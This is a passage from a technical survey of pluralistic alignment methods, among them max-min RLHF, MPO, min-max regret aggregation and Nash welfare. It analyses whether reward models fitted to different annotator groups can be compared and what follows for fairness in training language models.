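$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{g}\;-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^w,y^l)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w\mid x,g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x,g)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x,g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x,g)}\Big).$$

At each step, the algorithm samples a comparison from the data, raises the weight of that comparison's group according to the loss, and updates the policy in proportion to that weight. It divides by the group's share of the data in both updates, so large groups don't get more influence by appearing more often. For example, a group with 5% of the data comes up once in twenty steps, but its update is twenty times as large as its weight alone would give.

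If the loss is convex, as it is when the developer trains only the final layer, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. This guarantee applies to the average of the parameters over all steps, but the published algorithm returns those from the last step.

The formula includes the group $g$ in the prompt, so the developer has to know every annotator's group, and a flexible enough policy can give each group its own preferred response. The conflict in the two-type population would then disappear. Ramesh and colleagues use the fact that, in this setting, the robust and the ordinary KL-penalized problems have the same solution. The remaining problem is one of learning, because a single model with limited capacity and uneven data may predict some groups' choices worse than others'.

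A high DPO loss also doesn't necessarily mean a low reward. Even when the predicted preference probabilities are exactly right, the average loss is 0.37 for comparisons with a reward gap of 2 and 0.66 for comparisons with a gap of 0.5. A group with weak preferences between responses can therefore have the highest loss and receive the most weight, even though no change to the policy would help it much.

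In simulations, the robust method achieved a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary DPO and a version that weighted comparisons by the inverse of group size. When the groups were the same size but had different distributions of responses, the inverse-size weights had no effect, while the robust weights still reduced the worst-group loss.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a squared loss in place of the DPO loss. The robust version improved the worst group's loss and accuracy. It gave extra weight to the second and fifth groups, whose answers the model had predicted worst at the start. If the groups are numbered in the order listed, the fifth is Japan, which had the most data and so would have received the least weight under inverse-size weighting. The researchers acknowledge that the method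 offers no significant advantage when groups are similar in both size and difficulty.

### Mixing policies after training

MPO is closer to the original problem, because it produces a single policy for everyone. The developer first trains one policy $\pi_k$ per type with DPO or ordinary RLHF, and then combines them:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{w_k}.$$

This follows from the duality result. Each type's reward is $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When we substitute this into the formula for $\pi_w$, the reference policy cancels because the weights sum to one, leaving the product above. Only the $K$ weights are still unknown. The developer can find them without reinforcement learning by sampling responses from the reference policy, computing their probabilities under every $\pi_k$, and adjusting the weights with multiplicative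 updates.

The mixture requires all $K$ policies to be in memory whenever the model answers. It is also exact only when the policies' probabilities are combined over whole responses. Language models write one token at a time, and combining the probabilities for each next token only approximates the mixture.

MPO also drops the term in the objective that depends only on the prompt, which amounts to subtracting the best penalized value each type could achieve for that prompt. The policy therefore minimizes the largest shortfall from that best value instead of maximizing the lowest reward. In the two-type population, both types have the same best value, so the two objectives give the same policy.

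Wang, Gui and colleagues tested the method with Qwen 2.5-7B on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They measured how often language-model judges preferred each policy's answers to the reference model's, and compared the policies by their lowest win rate across the three qualities. MaxMin-RLHF used separate, publicly available reward models. Reward Soups, an older method, combined the three policies with equal weights.

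| Method | Lowest win rate, $\beta=0.1$ | Lowest win rate, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

With $\beta=0.1$, every method made at least one quality worse than in the reference model. MaxMin-RLHF came last in both columns, behind a method that does not search for the worst-off objective. This may be due to the instability of the loop, the quality of the public reward models, or both.

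A type may need no weight of its own if its preferences overlap with another type's. With $\beta=0.1$, for example, the weight on humour fell almost to zero because the policy trained for harmlessness already scored well on the humour reward.

Leaving out a type that does need weight is more harmful. Removing one of the three policies from the mixture with $\beta=0.5$ lowered the average reward for the missing quality below the reference model's in every case. For helpfulness, the reward fell from 0.05 standard deviations above the reference to 0.11 below. The same would happen to a minority type that the fitted mixture missed. MPO cannot find such a type because it requires data already sorted by preference.

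### The original experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their loop in 2024 on models small by current standards. They used GPT-2 for the film-review experiment with the 80:20 split. The pooled policy wrote positive reviews, as the majority wanted, but they were long. The max-min policy wrote short, positive reviews, which satisfied both groups.

However, the groups hardly disagreed. Those who wanted positive reviews were almost indifferent to length, and those who wanted short reviews were almost indifferent to sentiment. A short, positive review is therefore excellent for both, like a version of response 3 that everyone ranks first. The experiment shows that pooling can neglect a minority even when one response would suit everyone, but it does not test how the max-min rule handles groups that want incompatible things. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller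 minorities, the max-min policy served the minority worse.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of simulated groups to compare the max-min policy with policies trained on pooled reward models at different ratios of the first group to the second. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's answers beat those of the untrained Tulu2-7B according to each group's preferences. The table gives the win rates for the second group, which is the minority in every unbalanced dataset.

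| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 44.0% | 51.7% | 48.9% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 48.0% | 49.4% | 46.7% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |

The max-min policy scores 10 to 15 points higher than the 10:1 policy, but the two differ in both reward model and data balance. The max-min policy used a mixture learned from groups of equal size, while the 10:1 policy used a pooled model trained on far less data from the second group.

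The 1:1 row is the fair comparison, because both methods used balanced annotators there. The max-min policy's advantage for the second group shrinks to 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points, and its win rates for the first group are 0.8 to 1.9 points higher. All six differences favour the max-min policy, which is mild evidence of a real improvement, but they share the same prompts and judge, and none is statistically significant alone. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 7 points for each win rate and up to 10 points for the difference between two win rates.

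## Whether rewards of different types can be compared

To find the worst-off type, a developer has to compare rewards fitted to different types' choices. Choices between responses provide only part of the information needed to do this.

### Levels and units

Welfare economists distinguish comparing levels, which means asking whether type A is better off than type B, from comparing units, which means asking whether type A would gain more from a change than type B would lose. Someone may be able to compare units without being able to compare levels. For example, an employer who knows only how much each person's pay rose last year can tell who got the largest rise, but not who earns the least.

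Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had concentrated on the extremes where welfare is either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all, and worked out the cases in between. In a lecture, *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977), he described the conditions on a welfare rule as ways of excluding information. If a rule must give the same answer after the welfare numbers are changed in some way, it cannot use any information that the change destroys. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that allowing more information is the most promising way around Arrow's theorem, which says that no rule based only on people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

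Applying this test to reward models means replacing each type's reward $r_k$ with $a\,r_k+b_k$, where the scale $a$ is the same for all types but the constant $b_k$ may differ. Units remain comparable across types, but levels do not. The change multiplies any weighted sum of the rewards by $a$ and adds a constant, so the best policy stays the same if the developer also multiplies $\beta$ by $a$. Weighted sums therefore need only comparable units. This includes the plain sum, which Harsanyi's theorem supports, as *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarizes it. The max-min rule needs comparable levels, because the constants can change which type has the lowest reward.

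The absolute level of a type's rewards can't be determined from Bradley–Terry data, because adding a constant to all of that type's rewards for a given prompt doesn't change the preference probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

Whether the data supply units depends on noise. Suppose annotators of type $k$ choose according to

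$$P_k(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y')}{s_k}\right),$$

where a larger $s_k$ means less consistent choices. The data then reveal only the ratio $r_k/s_k$. If members of a type pick one response 88% of the time, they may have a reward gap of 2 and a noise level of 1, or a gap of 1 and a noise level of 0.5. The units are comparable only if every type has the same $s_k$. Liu and colleagues list attention, expertise and consistency among the ways in which annotators differ, and they add that even one consistency parameter per annotator is a simplification, because it has to hold in every context.

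### An added constant changes the policy

In the two-type population, the max-min policy gives each type an expected reward of 1.23. Adding 1 to all of type B's rewards makes the three responses worth 1, 3 and 2.5 to its members, but doesn't change their predicted choices.

Under the policy trained for type A alone, type A receives 1.671 and type B receives 1.678 on the new scale. Type A is therefore the worst-off type even under its own best policy. No other policy gives type A a higher reward net of the KL penalty, so this policy is now the max-min solution. On the old scale, type B receives 0.678, little more than half of what it received before.

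Adding a smaller constant has a smaller effect. Adding 0.5 to type B's rewards raises the max-min weight on type A from 0.50 to 0.73, and type A then receives 1.46 and type B 0.96 on the original scale. Adding more than 0.993 makes the policy optimize for type A alone. Subtracting the same amounts from type B's rewards would favour type B instead.

These constants don't affect the likelihood, so in real reward models they depend on how the developer initialized each model and on incidental details of training. The max-min objective depends only on each type's average constant over prompts, but nothing makes these averages equal across types. The algorithm published by Chakraborty and colleagues still picks the type with the lowest learned reward without first shifting the reward models to a common zero point.

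Researchers who combine several reward models for other reasons have met the same problem. *Helping or Herding* (2023) studies groups of reward models trained on the same preferences, where a developer might take the lowest score as a cautious estimate. If the models have different constants, the paper points out, the minimum is meaningless. Its remedy is to add a small penalty to the training loss:

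$$\eta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y^w)+r(x,y^l)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty, not a mixture weight. The penalty pulls the average reward of the compared responses towards zero. This is sensible when all the models estimate one reward function, since they should have the same zero point. Types have different reward functions, so giving them a common zero assumes something about which types are better off.

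### Choosing a zero and a scale

The simplest such assumption is that all types are equally well off under the reference policy. A developer subtracts each type's expected reward under that policy, so that every reward function has a mean of zero, and then maximizes the smallest gain. This removes all the added constants, but it leaves in place any unfairness already in the reference policy. For example, the reference policy from the previous section that favours type A, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, gives type A an expected reward of 1.65 and type B 0.65. After the subtraction both types start at zero, and the new max-min policy gives each a gain of about 0.04, so type A stays one point ahead in the original rewards.

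A type that is indifferent between all responses has zero gain under every policy. The smallest gain can therefore never be positive, and training can do no better than return the reference policy unchanged. A cluster of annotators who answer at random would have much the same effect.

Another option is to give all types the same range. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) rescales each person's rewards so that the worst possible policy for that person scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes differences in both constants and scale, but a response that one type strongly dislikes can then change the result even if it almost never occurs. Suppose the model can also produce a fourth response, which the reference policy gives once in a million answers. Type A values it at 0 and type B at −8. Type B's range now runs from −8 to 2, so the three ordinary responses score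 0.80, 1.00 and 0.95 for its members. Type B therefore looks well off whichever of the three the policy favours, and the max-min policy again becomes type A's own optimum (with $\beta$ halved to match the new scale).

A common range also gives people who barely care as much weight as people who care a great deal. Alamdari and colleagues leave out anyone who is completely indifferent, but someone whose best and worst policies differ by 0.01 counts in full. They use the common range mainly for convenience, because the rules they recommend depend only on how each person ranks the policies. In one such rule, a policy's score for a person is the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. These rules don't require comparing levels or units between people, but they ignore how strongly anyone prefers one policy to another.

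Some theoretical papers set the zero point of each group's reward by assuming a form for the reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that preference comparisons leave a constant undetermined in each group's reward. But they assume bounded linear rewards, where each group's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and say that this makes comparisons between groups well defined. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a similar model and add a fixed constant $C_0$ to keep all rewards positive. They remark that another choice of $C_0$ may lead to a different best policy. Under the max-min rule, the choice of $C_0$ doesn't change the best policy, because every group gets the same constant.

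The main problem is that the features have an arbitrary origin. Suppose the three responses have the features (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5), and type A cares only about the first feature and type B only about the second. This reproduces the rewards of the two-type population. If the second feature is measured from a different starting point, the features could become (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1.5, 2.5). The differences between responses and both types' weights stay the same, but all of type B's rewards rise by 1. Both versions are bounded and linear, yet they lead to the two different policies calculated above. The assumption makes the comparison well defined, but the answer depends on a coordinate system that is unrelated to anyone's welfare. In practice the features usually come from a late layer of a language model, whose origin is no more meaningful.

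Asking annotators for ratings instead of choices would not make their rewards comparable either. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) argues that a shared rating scale does not make annotators' utilities comparable, since a strict and a forgiving annotator can use it differently. It suggests that shared reference points might help in some tasks. In machine translation, for example, a developer could show all annotators one correct and one incorrect translation to fix the ends of the scale. This would not work for a prompt about grief, because no reply to it is one that everyone would call correct.

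### Measuring regret instead

Another remedy is to compare types by their regret. For type $k$, whose own policy is $\pi_k$, this is

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k].$$

Adding a constant to $r_k$ doesn't change the regret for type $k$, because the constant appears in both terms of the regret and cancels. This is true even if the constant varies by prompt, because both terms average over the same prompts. A developer can then look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across types, net of the KL penalty.

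In the two-type population, each type gets a reward of 1.67 from the policy that is best for it. The max-min policy therefore leaves each type with a regret of 0.44, and it also minimizes the larger of the two regrets. Weighting the types by size leaves type A with a regret of 0.15 and type B with 0.78. These regrets stay the same if we add 1 to type B's rewards.

Scale is still a problem. Suppose type B's annotators choose with half as much noise as type A's, so the fitted model doubles type B's rewards. The table below compares the policies that result from different ways of measuring how well off each type is. Each cell gives type A's expected reward and then type B's, on the original scale. The last column uses the original rewards with the reference policy that favours type A.

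| Measure | Original | B's rewards plus 1 | B's rewards doubled | Reference favours A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1.23 / 1.23 | 1.67 / 0.68 | 1.59 / 0.80 | 1.25 / 1.25 |
| Gain over the reference | 1.23 / 1.23 | 1.23 / 1.23 | 1.27 / 1.22 | 1.69 / 0.69 |
| Common range | 1.23 / 1.23 | 1.23 / 1.23 | 1.23 / 1.23 | 1.25 / 1.25 |
| Regret | 1.23 / 1.23 | 1.23 / 1.23 | 0.98 / 1.50 | 1.51 / 0.96 |

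Under raw reward, doubling type B's rewards makes the type appear better off than it is, so the optimization gives it less weight. Under regret, the doubling makes type B's losses appear twice as large, so it gets more weight. Using regret would help a type whose members answer carefully and hurt one whose members answer carelessly, though neither has a stronger claim. The common range does best in this table only because none of the four cases includes an extreme response.

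Min-max regret needs only comparable units, so it suits Bradley–Terry data better than the max-min rule does. It also applies a different moral standard. If the members of one type want replies in a language that the reference policy never writes, a policy trained for them alone could not provide such replies either, so their regret is small however badly the model serves them. Someone who cares about the worst-off, as Rawls did, would regard this as a failure, while someone who only asks that no group give up too much for a shared policy might accept it. Since comparisons carry no information about levels, a developer who shares Rawls's concern needs other evidence to address it.

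### Min-max regret aggregation

Chidambaram and colleagues use regret to merge the policies that EM-DPO has trained, one for each type. They call the method min-max regret aggregation (MMRA). Its objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_k w_k\Big([R_k(\pi)]^+ +\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

where $[R]^+$ replaces negative regret with zero. Regret can be negative because the KL penalty holds back each type's own policy. In the two-type population, a policy that always gives response 1 provides type A with a reward of 2, compared with 1.67 from the policy trained for it.

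The method needs no reward models, since the implicit rewards of the type policies are enough:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

The developer can estimate the first term once, from responses sampled from $\pi_k$. The second requires new responses from the current policy at every step, scored by all $K$ type policies. Because this takes a lot of computation and memory, Chidambaram and colleagues ran a lighter version in their experiments. It starts from the reference policy with equal weights on the types and repeats four steps:

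1. Give each annotator the weight $\sum_k w_k\gamma_{ik}$, where $\gamma_{ik}$ is the responsibility of type $k$ for annotator $i$.
2. Train the policy with DPO for a few batches, using these weights on the annotators' comparisons.
3. Estimate every type's regret under the new policy.
4. Set the type weights in proportion to $\exp(sR_k)$, where $s$ is a step size, so that types with more regret count for more.

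The second step is an approximation because DPO on reweighted comparisons produces a pooled fit for a population with different shares instead of maximizing a weighted sum of rewards. In the two-type population with equal weights, the difference is small, and each type's regret is 0.46 instead of 0.44.

They also describe a version that needs no further training and answers each prompt with a type policy picked at random. Finding the best probabilities is a small zero-sum game, which a standard algorithm solves with an error roughly proportional to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. In the two-type population, the best mixture uses each policy half the time and gives each type a regret of 0.50. This mixture does worse than the trained policy because neither type policy gives response 3, the compromise, a probability above 0.35.

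The experiments compared the lighter version with plain DPO and with picking a type policy uniformly at random. Each row gives the four types' regret on one dataset. For GlobalOpinionQA, the types are Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, in that order.

| Dataset and method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, MMRA | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
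| GlobalOpinionQA, plain DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, random policy | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
| MPI, MMRA | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| MPI, plain DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |
| MPI, random policy | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |

On GlobalOpinionQA, MMRA reduced the maximum regret by 46% compared with plain DPO, from 3.18 to 1.73. An annotator would prefer the better response 96% of the time if the reward gap were 3.18, and 85% of the time if it were 1.73. On MPI the reduction was 17%, and the regret of the fourth type rose slightly. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the method as "almost halving the regret values", which fits only the GlobalOpinionQA result. At least one of the four types fitted to MPI is surplus, since there were only three personalities, yet minimizing the maximum regret protects it as much as the others.

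It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the regret weights. An annotator's responsibilities sum to one, so with equal type weights every annotator has the same weight and the first round is plain DPO. The weights then barely change because the published step size is only 0.01. If Mexico's regret is 3.18 and the others' are zero, the formula in the fourth step gives Mexico a weight of 0.256 instead of 0.25. Multiplying the previous weights at each update, as such algorithms normally do, would bring Mexico to about 0.39 after 20 rounds. The 20 rounds also make more than three passes through the training data, while the settings for EM-DPO list one. Longer training alone can move a policy further from the reference and reduce measured regret. Comparing the results with those of a version whose weights are fixed at one quarter would show how much the regret weights contribute.

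The measured regrets also have the scale problem. Each type's regret is in units of its own policy's implicit reward, whose scale depends on how long and on how much data that policy trained. EM-DPO's average reward margin was almost twice as large for Pakistan, the largest group, as for Britain, the smallest. British respondents may have milder preferences, or their policy may have learned less because it had fewer comparisons. In the second case, MMRA would underestimate what they lose.

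### Does entropy identify the worst-off type?

Mukherjee and colleagues propose a way to identify the worst-off type without using its reward level. According to their lemma, the type with the lowest expected reward under the max-min policy is the one whose own optimal policy has the highest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, so this would be the type with the least definite preferences. Their bound on how much data the max-min objective needs, described in the previous section, depends on this lemma. Their training algorithm doesn't use the lemma, because it picks the type with the lowest estimated reward.

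The lemma cannot hold for arbitrary constants, because adding a constant to a type's rewards changes its expected reward but not its optimal policy or the entropy of that policy. Suppose the two-type population is joined by a third type whose members are indifferent between the three responses. Its optimal policy is the uniform reference policy, which has an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three responses. The optimal policies of types A and B have an entropy of 0.88. The indifferent type is the worst-off if it values every response at 0 and the best-off if it values every response at 2. Its members would make the same choices in both cases, and by the lemma, it is the worst-off in both.

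The proof in the extended version of the paper by Mukherjee and colleagues shows what normalization the lemma needs. It replaces each type's reward with the implicit reward of that type's optimal policy $\nu_u$, which omits the term $\beta\log Z_u(x)$, although $Z_u$ differs between types. This step is valid if $\beta\log Z_u$, the best value a type can reach net of the KL penalty, has the same average for every type. A developer could arrange this by subtracting $\beta\log Z_u(x)$ from each reward, as MPO does when it mixes policies.

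However, the lemma still fails after this subtraction. The indifferent type now has a reward of 0 for every response, while types A and B each receive −0.23 under the max-min policy. The indifferent type has the highest entropy, so the highest-entropy type is the best-off. The mistake is in a later step of the proof, which replaces a cross-entropy (the average of $-\log\nu_u$ over responses from the shared policy) with an entropy (the same average over responses from the type's own policy). The two are equal if the shared policy is the type's own, but the max-min problem is interesting only when types want different policies.

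When the reference policy is uniform and $\beta\log Z_u$ is the same for every type, the type whose optimal policy has the highest entropy would receive the lowest reward if every type had its own policy. But a type's reward under a shared policy depends on how far the other types' preferences conflict with its own, and the entropy of its own optimal policy contains no information about those preferences.

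## Expected utility, Nash welfare and leximin as alternatives

Under both the max-min rule and min-max regret, the type that currently fares worst determines the direction of training. Welfare economists have more often recommended maximizing the average, and a family of rules lies between the average and the minimum.

### From the average to the minimum

Let $v_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be type $k$'s payoff, its expected reward minus the KL penalty that all types share. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combine several rewards by a power mean. Applied to types, it is

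$$M_p(\pi)=\Big(\sum_k \eta_k\,v_k(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1.$$

With $p=1$, this is the expected-utility objective. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean $\prod_k v_k^{\eta_k}$, which economists call Nash welfare. As $p$ approaches $-\infty$, it becomes the lowest payoff, and the mixture weights no longer affect it. With $p$ above 1, the objective would favor inequality.

The best policy for any $p$ is an ordinary RLHF policy for a weighted sum of the types' rewards, in which type $k$'s weight is proportional to $\eta_k v_k^{\,p-1}$. The exponent therefore sets how much extra weight a badly served type receives. If two types are the same size and one has half the other's payoff, it gets the same weight with $p=1$, twice the weight with $p=0$ and 64 times the weight with $p=-5$. In the two-type population, the rules give these expected rewards:

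| $p$ | Rule | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected utility | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| 0 | Nash welfare | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| −5 | – | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| −∞ | Max-min | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Rules between expected utility and max-min need positive payoffs measured from a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to all rewards of both types changes nothing for expected utility or max-min, but it changes the Nash row to 1.51 and 0.90, because payoffs of about 11.4 and 10.8 are proportionally almost equal. Xiong and Singh set the zero by requiring every reward function to have the same average, $C$, under a known base policy. The choice of $C$ can then matter as much as that of $p$, because a large $C$ brings any rule with a finite $p$ close to the plain average.

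The weights depend on the payoffs at the solution, so a developer cannot set them before training. Xiong and Singh instead choose a target level for the power mean and define a target set of all payoff combinations that reach it. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the direction from the current payoffs to this set and solves a weighted-sum problem in that direction. If the developer already has a policy for each reward, a practical version needs almost no further training.

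### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for $p=1$ is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences over lotteries. A policy is a lottery over responses, so the theorem applies to policies directly if we leave aside the KL penalty. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. One of these, independence, implies that someone who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and a coin toss that decides which one to play. A person with such preferences ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function $u_i$.
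2. The collective ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the collective ranking places them level.

It follows that the collective ranking maximizes a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

$$W(\pi)=c+\sum_i a_i\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[u_i].$$

The third premise implies that $W$ can depend only on the list of expected utilities. The first two imply that when two lotteries are mixed half and half, $W$ and each expected utility are the averages of their values for the two lotteries. $W$ must therefore be a weighted sum of the expected utilities plus a constant.

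The theorem does not determine the weights. They are positive if the collective ranking also favours any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. Making them equal requires also assuming that everyone counts the same and that utilities have comparable units. Each type then counts in proportion to its size. Equal weights are also a moral choice, since even an unweighted average implies a view of how value should be distributed (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026, *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*).

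Max-min violates the second premise. If the model can give only responses 1 and 2, the rule ranks always giving one equal to always giving the other, but it ranks the coin toss described earlier above both. The economist Peter Diamond defended this kind of ranking against Harsanyi in 1967, arguing that a fair chance has value in itself. One reply is that whoever loses the toss is no better off for having had a chance. That is less convincing for a language model that answers the same person many times, because over repeated tosses each type gets some of the answers it prefers.

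The first premise raises a more practical problem, because annotators choose between fixed responses and never between gambles. Their choices therefore don't show that the fitted reward $r_k$ is the utility function in the theorem. A reward gap measures how consistently annotators choose one response over another, which may be a poor guide to the risks they would accept to get the response they prefer.

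### The average as the only rule the data support

Shirali and colleagues give a different argument for the average. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant. Suppose a rule computes a collective score for each response from the types' rewards for that response, and must rank the responses in the same order for every set of reward functions that fits the data. They prove that, under mild conditions, the rule must be a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant, which excludes the minimum and the product. They give each person equal weight, since any other choice would need a strong justification.

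As a footnote in their paper shows, the theorem doesn't cover every rule that ranks responses consistently. The Borda count is one such rule, but it falls outside the theorem because a response's score also depends on the rewards of other responses. The same is true of any rule that measures each type's reward relative to a baseline, such as the reference policy or the type's own best policy. The theorem therefore rules out max-min on raw rewards, but not min-max regret or a product of gains over the reference policy. Shirali and colleagues also concede that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight.

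In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large types of reader assign rewards to short, medium and long summaries. The rewards are 0, 1 and 4 for the first type, 4, 1 and 0 for the second, and 0, 1 and 0 for the third. Short and long summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, so Shirali and colleagues criticize DPO for promoting mediocrity when it prefers the medium summary. But the medium summary is the only one that no type rates at 0. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, maximizing expected utility lowers the third type's average reward from 0.33 under the reference policy to 0.26. Max-min raises it to 0.58, but gives the other two types 1.42 each instead of the 1.74 they get under expected utility. The third type's rewards may be low because its preferences are mild rather than because it is poorly served, and we cannot tell which from the comparisons.

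Learning the average is harder than choosing it. Without information about annotators, as Shirali and colleagues prove, no method can always recover even the ranking of responses by average reward. The information helps most if one annotator of each type labels every comparison. Suppose there are $K$ equally large types, and let $\Delta_k$ be type $k$'s reward gap between the two responses. Since $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t)=e^t$,

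$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer the first})}{P(\text{all prefer the second})}=\prod_k\frac{\sigma(\Delta_k)}{\sigma(-\Delta_k)}=\exp\Big(\sum_k\Delta_k\Big).$$

Unanimous choices thus follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is $K$ times the average, and a developer can train on them with a rescaled version of DPO. This method is consistent, meaning it finds the best policy given unlimited data, but it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. With ten types, all nearly indifferent, only about one comparison in 500 is unanimous.

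Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods, which train the policy without a reward model. With more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the responses only through the probabilities of the policy and the reference policy must ignore the disagreements. In an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types, training on unanimous choices raised the policy's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they redrew the simulated labels for each comparison until all three types agreed, so the result doesn't account for the discarded labels.

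They suggest two ways around the problem. A developer who has pairs of choices by the same annotator can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and use this variance to correct the DPO loss, which gives an approximate answer. Alternatively, the developer can fit a reward model for each type, average them, and use the average to relabel the data for DPO. The second method requires the same reward models as max-min, so a developer who chooses expected utility may still have to find the types.

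### Estimating the average without the types

*The Sign Estimator* offers a less demanding method, which corrects a bias in the pooled fit. If rewards are linear and the differences in features between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's reward parameters. Each person's weight is the average over comparisons of $\sigma'(\Delta)$, the variance of that person's choice when the reward gap is $\Delta$. This variance falls from 0.235 at a gap of 0.5 to 0.105 at a gap of 2, so the pooled fit gives less weight to people with stronger preferences.

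The remedy is to replace the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which fits the reward model to the share of people who choose each response. The sign estimator instead counts how often the reward model ranks the chosen response higher, so only the majority's choice on each pair matters. Suppose people's deviations from the average reward are symmetric, so that each deviation is as common as its opposite. Then two responses with the same average reward each win half the time, and a response with a higher average wins more than half, so the majority's choice always agrees with the average.

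In a test on simulated people modelled on real ones, the method reduced the angle between the estimated and true average parameters from 63° to 41°, and the rate of disagreement with the population's preferences from 12% to 8%. The ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* also includes tests on real human feedback, in which the method predicted preferences better than the standard method and several methods that model groups explicitly.

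Two types of equal size always satisfy the symmetry assumption, but a small type with unusual preferences violates it unless another type of the same size deviates in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, nine tenths of annotators slightly prefer response 2 and one tenth find it offensive. Response 2 wins 56% of comparisons, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as the pooled fit does, even though the minority's strong dislike makes its average reward lower.

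Some loss is unavoidable without further assumptions. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measure it by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average that a method achieves. They scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that people prefer one response to another with probability $\sigma(b(u-u'))$, where a larger $b$ means more reliable choices. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

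$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

With $b=2$, people pick a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 88% of the time, and the limit is 1.31, so a method can guarantee at most 76% of the best average utility. With $b=5$, they pick the better response more than 99% of the time, and the guarantee falls to 39%. The logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so strong and overwhelming preferences produce similar choice probabilities. If these probabilities rose linearly with the gap, averaging people's choices would also average their utilities.

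Nash learning from human feedback, which is related to Nash welfare only by name, reaches this limit for the population as a whole, but its guarantee does not extend to any particular group. Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group in a given list at once, provided that the developer can observe each user's groups and give different users different answers. With human ratings of four coffees, their method had a distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The error for a group depends on how many of its members the developer samples, so achieving the same error for a group with 5% of users takes twenty times as many comparisons in total as for the whole population.

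### The untrained policy as a fallback

Under expected utility, type B gets a reward of 0.89, down from 1.17 under the untrained reference policy. Its members supplied a fifth of the labels, and training on those labels made the model worse for them. A defender of expected utility can reply that the average reward rose from 1.17 to 1.40. But because expected reward already averages over prompts, the defender can't also argue that type B's gains on some prompts make up for its losses on others.

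Nash bargaining rules out this outcome. John Nash considered people who must agree on one option or else accept a known fallback. With the reference policy as the fallback, his solution is

$$\max_\pi\;\prod_k\big(v_k(\pi)-v_k(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)^{a_k},$$

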